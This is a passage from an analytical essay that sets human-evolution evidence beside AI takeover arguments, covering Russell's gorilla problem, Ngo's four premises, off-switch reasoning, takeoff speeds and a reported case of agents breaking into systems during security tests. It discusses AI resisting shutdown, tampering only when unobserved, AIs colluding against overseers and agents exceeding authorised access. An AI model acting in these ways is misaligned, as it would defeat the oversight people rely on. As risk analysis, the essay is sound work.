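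Climate does not explain the Neanderthals' disappearance well either. A team led by Marco Vidal-Cordasco estimated how much food was available in Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago, and ran thousands of simulations with and without modern humans. Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026) reports that Neanderthals survived in 98 per cent of the runs in which modern human numbers stayed low, even when conditions turned severe. The cold emptied some regions, but Neanderthals usually survived elsewhere.

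The risk rose sharply once modern humans multiplied and spread. They occupied land that Neanderthals would otherwise have resettled after a cold spell, and the Neanderthal groups that lost touch with their neighbours were the most vulnerable. None of this required fighting or better tools. *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2026) reached a compatible result using habitat maps. According to ScienceAlert, it found that the areas best suited to Neanderthals were less well connected than those that suited modern humans.

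A model of the Iberian Peninsula seems to conflict with this. According to *Archaeology*, Neanderthals in the model were highly sensitive to swings in climate, and in most runs they never met modern humans. But Iberia is a single region, and Vidal-Cordasco's team also found that climate could leave single regions without Neanderthals.

One population can replace another without being more capable. Suppose two equally able populations take over each other's territory at random. Each one's chance of ending up with all of it equals its share at the start, so newcomers who hold 1 per cent will lose 99 times out of 100. But if new bands keep arriving from Africa, the newcomers can try again after each failure, whereas a single loss eliminates the Neanderthals. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman built a model on this idea and ran it hundreds of thousands of times. In most runs the Neanderthals were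 gone within 12,000 years, according to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on the Extinction of Neanderthals* (2017). They assumed that only one species could remain, so the model's result is which species disappeared and how fast.

Larger numbers may also have given modern humans an advantage in skill. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (2026) builds on the idea that larger populations keep and improve more technology, which in turn feeds larger populations. Of two groups with equally good brains, one could then end up small and poorly equipped and the other large and well equipped. If that happened, modern humans were more capable as a society without being more intelligent as individuals.

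The gentlest explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance is that modern humans absorbed them through interbreeding. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) model small parties of modern humans occasionally joining Neanderthal groups. If newcomers make up a fraction χ of the breeding adults at each arrival, the share of Neanderthal gene variants left after j arrivals is (1 − χ)ʲ. With two newcomers in a group of 30, about half the Neanderthal variants remain after ten arrivals and about half of one per cent after 77. At one arrival every 150 years, 77 arrivals take about 11,500 years. The model gives neither side any advantage except that the supply of modern humans never runs out.

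If this had happened widely, late Neanderthals should carry plenty of recent modern human DNA. Geneticists have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and have found no recent modern human ancestor for any of them. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia whose genomes are more than 40,000 years old had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Amadei and colleagues suggest that the late Neanderthals we can still recognise came from isolated groups that had not mixed with modern humans. That is possible, but all 16 would have to be exceptions. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues mention another possibility, that the children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans. Neanderthal groups would then have lost some of their children to modern human groups while remaining unmixed themselves.

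The arrival of modern humans is the most likely reason that Neanderthals disappeared when they did, and their small, scattered population probably explains why they could not recover. Whether modern humans were more intelligent is unsettled. Models can produce the extinction whether they give both species equal abilities or give modern humans an advantage, so the extinction alone doesn't show which is right. No one has substantiated a war between the two species, as *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* points out. Sahlins (2026), in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'*, treats accounts of the extinction as projections of modern fears. If that is right, a writer who cites the Neanderthals to support a fear about machines may be relying on an account shaped by someone else's fears.

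### Large mammals

Human abilities more clearly decided the fate of the large mammals. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. The extinct species include giant ground sloths and many relatives of the elephant. Most of the extinctions happened within the last 50,000 years. Losses were moderate in Africa and southern Asia and almost total in Australia and its neighbouring islands.

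Svenning and colleagues argue that climate explains this pattern poorly. The losses came at widely different times in different places and occurred in every climate zone from the Arctic to the tropics, yet small animals and plants were hardly affected. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, found that large species that survived also declined as humans spread, and that climate did not explain the decline. However, *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026) still describes the causes as debated, with environmental change as a possible contributor.

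Hunters could drive a slow-breeding species to extinction without killing large numbers at once. If a population can grow by at most 3 per cent a year and hunters take 5 per cent, it halves in about 35 years. This can happen without anyone intending it, and over a large territory people may not notice the decline.

### Livestock

Some other animals multiplied under human control. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that the world's livestock contain about 0.1 gigatonnes of carbon, humans about 0.06, and all wild mammals, including whales, about 0.007. By that measure, livestock outweigh wild mammals about 14 to 1.

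The figures for wild animals are uncertain, both now and in the past. Bar-On estimates that the total mass of large land mammals, including people and livestock, has more than quadrupled since before the great extinctions. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* questions this comparison, since there may have been many more wild herbivores then than it assumes. For the present, a rival calculation puts the total live weight of 158 wild species at 55 million tonnes, which Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) reject as far too high in *Reply to Santini et al*. Even that would be less than a tenth of the weight of the world's livestock.

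*Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya* reports that 18 common wild species on the country's rangelands declined by 68 per cent on average between 1977 and 2016. Over the same period, the number of sheep and goats rose by 76 per cent, while the number of cattle fell by a quarter.

The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627, yet about 1.5 billion cattle are alive today. Domestication has been a great success as a way of leaving descendants, but people decide which cattle breed, what they eat and when they die, and usually kill them long before old age.

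The last column of the table is a matter of judgement, since nobody can rerun this history with cleverer gorillas or duller humans.

| Species | Relation to humans | Outcome | Probable cause | Was intelligence the decisive difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African *Homo erectus*, or a close relative | Forebear | Changed into later humans, now more than 8 billion | Gradual evolution and mixing between populations | No: its own descendants replaced it |
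| Javanese *Homo erectus* | Sister lineage | Extinct a little over 100,000 years ago | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chimpanzees and bonobos | Closest living relatives | Roughly 185,000 to 320,000 in the 2010s | Hunting, loss of forest, disease | In part: the worst declines followed modern technology |
| Gorillas | Living sister lineage | A little over 300,000 in the 2010s | Hunting, loss of forest, Ebola | In part, as with chimpanzees |
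| Orangutans | Living sister lineage | About 120,000 in the 2010s | Loss of forest, killing by people | In part, as with chimpanzees |
| Neanderthals | Extinct sister lineage | Gone about 40,000 years ago; 2–3 per cent of the DNA of non-Africans | Spread of modern humans into a small, scattered population | Not established |
| Denisovans | Extinct sister lineage | Date of extinction unknown; perhaps 3–5 per cent of the DNA of Papuans | Unknown | Unknown |
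| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more | Distant relatives | 46 of 57 species lost | Mainly human pressure; the role of climate is in dispute | Probably, through weapons and cooperation |
| Livestock | Distant relatives | About 14 times the mass of all wild mammals | Domestication | Probably for human control; usefulness to people for the growth in numbers |

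## Does the fate of gorillas show that more intelligent machines would be dangerous?

Gorillas' survival now depends mostly on what people do, and gorillas have no say in it. Several writers on AI fear that humans would end up in a similar position if they built machines much more intelligent than themselves. Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this argument, and Richard Ngo has developed it in more detail.

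### Russell's gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) starts from the claim that people control their surroundings and other species because of their intelligence. He supposes that gorillas would think very badly of their situation, because people decide whether their species has a future. He defines the gorilla problem as whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

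The gorilla comparison raises a question about control. It does not predict extinction, since gorillas are still alive. A species can also lose its supremacy and keep some autonomy. A gorilla group in a guarded park has no power over the people around it but still decides where to feed and sleep, much as a small country may run its own affairs beside a far stronger neighbour. Humans might also keep a good deal of autonomy after losing their supremacy, but only for as long as the machines allowed it.

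Russell doesn't think we can learn from the comparison alone what would go wrong. If people's only reason for concern were an uneasy feeling about smarter machines, he writes, their only sensible response would be to ban human-level AI. He doubts this will happen, because such AI would be worth thousands of trillions of dollars and nobody knows in advance which ideas to ban. So he looks for a specific fault in how people build AI.

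Russell illustrates the danger with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. A machine may likewise achieve exactly the objective people gave it while ruining something they forgot to mention. Russell imagines a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours so it can test more treatments. This danger comes from giving a very capable machine a badly chosen objective, and nothing in the history of gorillas corresponds to that.

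Slate Star Codex's review of *Human Compatible* points out that Russell claims much less than Bostrom did in *Superintelligence* (2014). Russell argues only that AI will eventually become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that this is worth worrying about. He does not assume that AI will leap ahead within days.

Gorillas did not create humans; both descend from the same ancestors. An article in the Taipei Times (2024) nevertheless describes gorillas as having stayed at the level of those ancestors, and the ancestors as having brought about their own marginalisation. This more dramatic version of the gorilla story seems to fit AI so well because it describes a species that produces its own superior.

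### Ngo's four premises

*AGI safety from first principles* breaks the second species argument into steps. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Ngo described in an interview with Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, as AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. He claims that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all four of the following:

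1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human ones, and the AIs will pursue them at people's expense.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo supports the second premise by arguing that many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour, and that the goals an AI learns in training will sometimes grow in scope. He supports the third by arguing that human desires are complicated and that developers lack adequate tools for shaping an AI's goals. The fourth depends on things people can influence, such as how well they understand AI systems, how tightly they restrict them and how well they cooperate with one another.

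Ngo is most confident of the first premise, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident of the second. In each case he assumes that the earlier premises are true. He gives no numbers, but suppose someone thinks the four premises, in order, are 90, 60, 70 and 80 per cent likely on the same assumption. The chance that all four are true is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 30 per cent. Someone can therefore find every premise likely and still think the conclusion is probably false.

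A 30 per cent chance of losing control of the future would still be alarming. Ngo borrows an example from Russell, in which people receive a message from space that aliens will land within the next century. They might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, but they would still prepare. Ngo warns against applying this reasoning when someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1 per cent because, he says, the arguments then probably contain some basic confusion that needs clearing up first.

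In his essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a short version of the argument, which says that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary." Another short version is that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He admits that the argument is "very far from airtight logic", but likes the intuition it prompts. When he has time to say more, he adds that people could not stop superintelligent AIs whose goals conflicted with human interests.

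The steps that Ngo trusts least are hard to see in the short version. Calling AIs a "species" suggests beings that have their own purposes and compete with others for land and food. Anyone who accepts the word has more or less accepted the second premise and part of the third without hearing a reason for either.

### Would a machine want power?

Ngo himself points out that intelligence was not the only cause of human success. He writes that people would have got nowhere without a relentless drive to survive and thrive. This seriously weakens the comparison with gorillas. The humans who cleared the forests wanted food, land and money, but a machine could in principle be very good at solving problems without wanting any of these things.

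The usual reply, called instrumental convergence, is that machines with very different goals would share some subgoals, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running and has more resources. Russell gives the example of a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Money, computing power and scientific knowledge are also useful for nearly any objective.

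The strength of this reason depends on the circumstances. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch off the coffee machine on its way. If it leaves the switch alone, it will succeed at most 90 per cent of the time. If it can disable the switch without risk or any other drawback, it should, because it can then succeed every time. But suppose people watch for tampering and have a 30 per cent chance of catching the machine and shutting it down. Tampering then gives it at most a 70 per cent chance of success, so it does better to leave the switch alone.

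Ngo's second premise specifies large-scale goals because the size of a machine's goal also affects how many resources it can use. A machine whose goal is one cup of coffee has little use for a second power station, while one trying to make as many paper clips as possible can always use more metal. Such machines may also be hard to test. A weak machine may leave its off switch alone because it would probably be caught disabling it, and people could easily mistake this for a sign that a stronger machine would leave its switch alone too.

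Some well-known researchers reject this reasoning altogether, and Russell replies to several of them in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his book. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, says that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that building one in makes no difference, because a machine will acquire self-preservation as a subgoal of whatever objective people give it.

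This is a good answer to the claim that only an instinct could make a machine protect itself, but it doesn't show that every intelligent machine would. The argument applies only if the machine pursues a definite objective, plans far enough ahead to see that people might interfere, and expects resistance to help it achieve that objective. LeCun could accept the logic and still doubt that engineers will build many such machines.

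Russell's own remedy changes one of these assumptions. The talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024) proposes machines that must act in people's interests but are explicitly uncertain what those interests are. Such a machine could have a reason to leave its off switch working, because letting its user stop it can lead to a better expected result for the user. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 70 per cent chance of gaining its user 10 points and a 30 per cent chance of losing them 20. If it goes ahead without permission, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 point. If the user can tell whether the plan is good or bad and will switch the machine off when it is bad, the expected value is 0.7 × 10, or 7 points.

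The advantage disappears if the user is a poor judge. A user who decided by tossing a coin would let through half of all plans, regardless of quality, and the expected value would fall to half a point. The machine would then do better to ignore its user. The remedy also works only if engineers can build machines that have this aim, and Russell says his methods are still some way from replacing products like ChatGPT. But if the remedy can work at all, instrumental convergence is a feature of some designs rather than of intelligence itself.

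Machines might also acquire human drives through imitation. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly by having them imitate what people write. Russell argues that a system that learns to imitate goal-driven beings is likely to acquire similar goals. He mentions AI systems that have tried to persuade users to marry them, which is a normal goal for a person but not for a machine. If he is right, the difference between humans and machines that Ngo noticed may be smaller than it looks. But people also express affection, guilt and concern for others in their writing, and imitation should pass on some of these too.

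This reasoning about what machines would want may rely too much on human psychology. Ngo concedes that this may be a fair criticism of his own account of AI goals, but replies that nobody has a clear alternative. The lack of an alternative explains why people reason this way, but it is no reason to trust the results. That weakness fits with his placing the second premise last.

### Gorillas did not design humans

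Unlike gorillas, which had no influence over what humans are like, humans can influence what their machines are like. Russell draws the same contrast between aliens, whom we could only wait for, and AI, over which we have some say. In his 2024 talk, he objects to the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that AI arrives like an alien spaceship and somebody must then make it harmless. He would rather people built AI to be safe from the start. The gorilla comparison can encourage the same mistake, since it presents the more intelligent beings as outside the weaker ones' control from the beginning.

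The comparison with gorillas provides no evidence for Ngo's third premise, that the goals of more intelligent machines will conflict with ours. Human goals conflict with those of gorillas because no one ever tried to make them agree, so we cannot tell from this case how often such an attempt would fail.

People may not really design their AI systems. In the talk, Russell imagines an aviation industry that gave up on aeroplanes and bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. The birds grew big enough, but in every test they ate the passengers or dropped them in the sea. He means that developers of current AI reward the behaviour they want without understanding what produces it, so they cannot offer the kind of guarantee people expect from an aeroplane. A bird breeder still has far more influence over the birds than gorillas had over humans, but much less than an engineer has over an engine.

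Developers can also test machines before relying on them. Russell notes that they can find many faults in ordinary self-driving cars through simulators and supervised drives. He doubts that this will work for a superintelligent system that affects the whole world, because there is no simulator for the world and developers wouldn't get a second attempt.

Carlsmith adds a reason to be careful about what tests show, using the example of Timothy Treadwell. Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, petting them and telling of his love for them. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clear the site said Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith suggests that AIs will be the reverse, nonhuman minds in human costumes, because developers train them to seem human and they may have their own reasons to seem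 more human than they are. An AI's friendly manner would therefore be weak evidence that its goals are friendly.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell replies that the program might understand them and not count them as problems. He relies on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a self-driving car that becomes a better driver does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

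Russell is right that understanding a harm is different from wanting to avoid it. A swindler can understand the harm he does and do it anyway. But the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce when they select systems for being helpful to people. Supporting Ngo's third premise therefore requires evidence about actual training, which neither the gorilla comparison nor the thesis can provide.

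### Many humans, many machines

Humans took control of the gorillas' future without a common plan. Farmers, hunters, miners and governments all pursued their own ends, often in conflict with one another, and hardly any of them were thinking about gorillas. People could likewise lose control to many AI systems collectively, even if those systems competed with each other and no single one tried to take over.

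Having several stronger parties can help a weaker one if some of them take its side. Rangers protect mountain gorillas from poachers, and an AI system that served people might similarly protect them from systems that did not. Ngo, in his interview with Filan, doubts that having many AI systems would add much safety, because developers can easily copy a finished system, and whether the copies are aligned depends on whether the original is. His argument is convincing for copies of one system, but less so for systems that rival companies train in different ways, since these might fail differently and could be used to check one another. However, they might also find it useful to cooperate against the people in charge of them.

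Humans have more means of resisting than gorillas do. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, a futurist account of these risks, says people can control animals stronger than themselves because they have technology, act together in large numbers, and can outwit the animals. People could not count on outwitting a superintelligent machine, but they would still begin with all the factories, power stations and armies, and they can agree on rules in advance, which gorillas cannot do. But people are divided, and a government or company that expects to gain an advantage over its rivals may give an AI system powers that everyone would have been safer withholding.

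Gorillas have none of the tools that humans have. With AI, some people would probably control powerful machines well before any machine was independent of everyone. People without such machines could then lose control and end up in something like the gorillas' position while other humans were still in charge.

### A species or a technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say it is a mistake to compare AI to a species at all. They complain that both hopeful and fearful visions of AI tend to treat it as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They place AI alongside electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but were still "normal" technologies in their sense.

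They argue in part that we should measure power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. The history of the apes partly supports this, since ape populations fell most steeply after the arrival of modern technology, not after human brains grew larger. If technology made the difference, and AI is a technology that people use, then AI might make people more powerful without putting anyone in the gorillas' position.

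Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are costly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes their examples before disputing them. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of improvement had to be safe enough for real roads. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. New knowledge about medicine or society often requires experiments on people, and more thinking can't make those experiments go faster.

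The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress in AI, makes several replies. One addresses the objection, which Kelly also makes, that intelligence has no single scale. The group cites a parody that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human, since size might mean height, weight or volume. This is a fair answer to anyone who says "more intelligent" is meaningless, but it does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that intelligence and power are different.

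A better reply is that technology is a product of intelligence, so a machine that could do research might invent a lot of it. Ngo asks us to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists thinking a thousand times faster than normal. In six months they would do 500 years of thinking. He grants that they would find it harder to deal with the outside world, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delays. How much power the scientists gained would depend on how far they could get without new experiments, which probably varies a lot between fields.

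The reply most relevant to control comes from AI Futures Project, which argues that the boldest users will set the pace of AI adoption, not the most careful ones. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although hospitals are slow to approve official tools. It worries most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can immediately use their own systems to build better ones. Slow adoption by hospitals would be no protection if the people who run laboratories and armies quickly handed important decisions to AI.

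This seems to me the strongest reply, because it starts from the premise that power is what matters and explains how machines might get it. People would gradually give it to them because the machines were useful. But asking an AI for advice is far from letting it decide, and a doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT can ignore the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about control only if people gave up the power to overrule their machines, or formally kept it but could no longer use it.

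Both essays date from 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security tests. These incidents make it harder to maintain that AI agents are just like earlier technologies, such as electricity, which do not look for ways around their safeguards. Someone who regards AI as a normal technology could still treat the incidents as security failures that better isolation and monitoring would prevent. They are some evidence that agents will take harmful steps that nobody asked for, which makes Ngo's second premise more plausible. They are much weaker evidence for his fourth premise, because the agents gained access to only some computers for a time, and people found out.

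### Power and its use

The fate of gorillas shows that it is risky to depend on more powerful beings with other priorities, but it does not show what such beings will do. In the same part of Africa, some people have shot gorillas for meat and others have risked their lives as guards to protect them. Both groups had the same advantage in intelligence over gorillas, but they used it in opposite ways because they wanted different things. So even if we knew that machines would one day have as much power over us as we have over gorillas, we could not infer whether they would treat us well or badly.

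The comparison gives us a reason to ask who will hold power over whom, and whether those who give power away could take it back. Gorillas never had power over humans to give away, but people still decide which computers, laboratories and weapons an AI system may operate. Ngo told Filan that if people want to stop AIs from taking too much control, the decision will have to come from governments or regulators, because he doubts that engineers can build such a limit into the machines.

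## Was the step from ape to human a sudden jump, and would AI repeat it?

People can take power back from machines only if they notice in time that they are losing it. That would be hard if AI became far more capable in a single leap, and some writers think human evolution shows that such a leap is possible. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two species share most of their genes. Yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. If a modest biological change had such a large effect, a modest change to an AI might too.

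*Intelligence Explosion*, a popular version of the argument, describes an imaginary spirit who has watched life evolve for billions of years and now sees the first members of our genus. Animal brains have been improving for millions of years without any dramatic result, so the spirit might expect the new brain to speed things up by about 50 per cent. That estimate would be too low, because our genus goes on to develop farming, writing, science and industry.

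### Yudkowsky's argument and Hanson's answer

The argument comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He debated it with the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

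Yudkowsky points out that a cat learns all its life, but what it has learned disappears when it dies. Natural selection keeps its improvements but needs hundreds of generations to make even small ones. Humans were the first animals to invent a wide range of things and build on earlier inventions. But they have not yet redesigned their own brains, and a modern scientist has much the same brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own program would not have this limit, and each improvement could make it better at finding the next.

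Whether such a process takes off depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and the average number of new neutrons per neutron is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9 further improvements, one improvement produces about ten in total, including the first, and the process stops. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred. Nobody knows what k would be for an AI working on itself, and it would be hard to tell 0.9 from 1.1 in advance.

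Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue against one reason for expecting a low k, the idea that each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more resources than the last. Our ancestors did not need brains a hundred times larger to get from the apelike *Australopithecus* to modern humans. Their brains also grew as they improved, although the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had soon stopped being worthwhile, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work on less food. This is a good argument about the range between apes and humans, but much weaker evidence about higher intelligence, where the resources needed for each step could be quite different.

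Hanson replies that progress usually comes from many small insights from many people. His example is Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make tools that would help his team make better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. This loop of self-improvement looked very promising, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Yudkowsky thought the loop was too weak to be a fair test, because the tools left the engineers' brains unchanged.

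Hanson also distinguishes how large an innovation is from how widely it spreads. Useful genes rarely cross between species, so chimpanzees could not copy whatever had improved human brains. In notes on a conversation with Hanson, Open Philanthropy (2016) reports his view that early humans gained a decisive advantage because others could neither copy the innovation nor benefit from it through trade. Farming and industry spread more widely because people could copy their neighbours. Hanson expects AI to spread as farming and industry did, with rivals copying each other's advances.

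Yudkowsky answers that AI systems might well share improvements among themselves, but a person could not install a better brain algorithm or faster neurons. Both sides could be right, because copying improvements might stop any single AI from getting far ahead of the others while people fell behind all of them.

### What evolution was selecting for

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over Hanson's side of the argument with a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano accepts that human abilities rose very quickly, but he attributes this to a change in what natural selection favoured. A chimpanzee leaves more offspring by finding food and handling its rivals than by inventing things, so for millions of years selection did not favour skill with technology, even though a few simple changes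 might have made apes much better at it. Once circumstances changed and such skill helped apes leave more offspring, it could improve fast.

A strong runner who takes up cycling may improve very quickly because she already has the heart and lungs for it. A record of only her cycling would show a sudden jump, even though her fitness had risen steadily for years. Christiano argues that AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful the whole time, so they should find the easy gains as they go and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

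Christiano defines a "slow" takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve growth at roughly six times the current rate. He gives a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

Christiano argued that before anyone trains a really powerful AI, somebody will be able to train a slightly worse one. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky replied that evolution also produced *Homo erectus*, "a slightly worse human", before it produced us. *Homo erectus* and its close relatives made similar hand axes for more than a million years. So minds of intermediate intelligence may exist for a long time without having intermediate power.

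Christiano's argument also depends on developers working on the abilities that matter. They favor what improves current test results and products, so they might neglect an ability that is useful only in combination with others. But thousands of developers are trying different approaches, and unlike natural selection, they can pursue an idea that will take years to become useful. Large, easy improvements are therefore less likely to go unnoticed in AI than they were in apes, though it remains possible.

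### What made humans different

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether young children are simply cleverer than apes. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks concerned space, quantity, and cause and effect. In one, the child or ape had to keep track of a hidden reward when the experimenter moved it. The social tasks concerned communication, understanding what others intend, and learning by watching. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube and then handed the child or ape a similar tube.

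On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees succeeded about 68 per cent of the time, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74 per cent of the time, and both kinds of ape 33 to 36 per cent. If the human advantage at that age were general, the children should have led on both sets.

The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected to the comparison because the experimenters were human, so the children were dealing with their own species and the apes were not. Another weakness is that many of the apes were much older than the children, who still had most of their mental development ahead of them. Human adults easily beat chimpanzees at physical reasoning. The study is therefore good evidence that children are unusually ready to learn from other people, but not that this is the only advantage humans are born with.

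Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that learning from others accounts for most of our power. He calls the result cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and skills that improve over generations until no individual could have invented them. His examples include Robert Burke and William Wills, explorers who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but did not know how to prepare it safely. They grew weaker even when they had plenty of it, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

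Henrich also describes the Inuit of north-west Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, and the group lost the knowledge of how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors needed both but did not reinvent them, and they recovered the skills only when other Inuit arrived about forty years later. They had become much less capable without any change in their brains.

Small improvements in copying can greatly increase how much a culture accumulates. If a skill has a 90 per cent chance of passing from each generation to the next, it will last ten generations on average, counting the first. At 95 per cent it will last twenty, and at 99 per cent a hundred. The longer a skill lasts, the more chances someone has to improve it or combine it with another. Better learning makes culture more valuable, and in Henrich's account a richer culture then favours larger brains and still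 better learning.

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson similarly suggests that humans became somewhat better at watching others, matching their movements, controlling their own hands and making distinct sounds, and that together these changes crossed a threshold that let culture evolve. He sees no sign of a new brain architecture, but says that evidence of one would influence him.

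Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore agree more than the debate suggests. Both think that fairly small changes in the brain had enormous consequences, but they disagree about whether anything similar is likely to happen again. If the great gain came from starting to accumulate knowledge, AI may have no equivalent step, because developers already train it on what people have written.

Yudkowsky replies to this objection that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. A person needs years to teach a difficult skill, whereas AI systems might copy whole skills to one another at once. He also asks why the printing press had such large effects if speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit. But he grants that going from no sharing of knowledge to a little might be worth far more than going from a little to a lot, and that growth records alone are unlikely to settle the question.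 His reply makes further thresholds plausible, but it is not evidence that AI is close to one.

Whether the human change was sudden depends on what one measures. The dates in this table are approximate.

| Development | Years ago | Brain at the time |
|---|---|---|
| First known stone tools | 3 million | Little larger than a chimpanzee's |
| Early *Homo erectus* | Nearly 2 million | About two-thirds the size of ours |
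| Early *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | About the size of ours |
| Farming | 12,000 | No relevant change known |
| Writing | 5,000 | No relevant change known |
| Steam-powered industry | 250 | No relevant change known |

The largest gains in power came long after brains had reached their present size. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, which suggests that the cause was something people shared by then, such as a milder climate and richer cultures, rather than a new mutation in one population. The comparison between a chimpanzee and an astronaut therefore combines the millions of years it took for an ape to become a hunter-gatherer who could live almost anywhere with about 12,000 years of change within a single species.

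### The sharp left turn

In 2022 the AI researcher Nate Soares used the phrase "sharp left turn" for the possibility that an AI's abilities will suddenly generalise much further than its alignment does. People who take this possibility seriously often cite the human leap in ability, and separately compare human goals with what natural selection favoured.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. In most species, each generation learns a great deal but passes on almost nothing except its genes. Pope attributes the leap to culture, which let humans also pass on part of what they had learned.

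Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture should advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. The estimate is rough because it treats an update to a brain and a generation of selection as if they added similar amounts of information. But even if it is a thousand times too high, culture would still advance about 100 times faster.

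On this account, human brains did not have to become much better all at once, because they had always learned quickly and culture stopped most of that learning from being lost. Pope argues that AI developers waste far less learning than evolution did before culture, because they put most of their computing power into one large model. They don't run billions of training steps, delete the result and then make one small change to the design.

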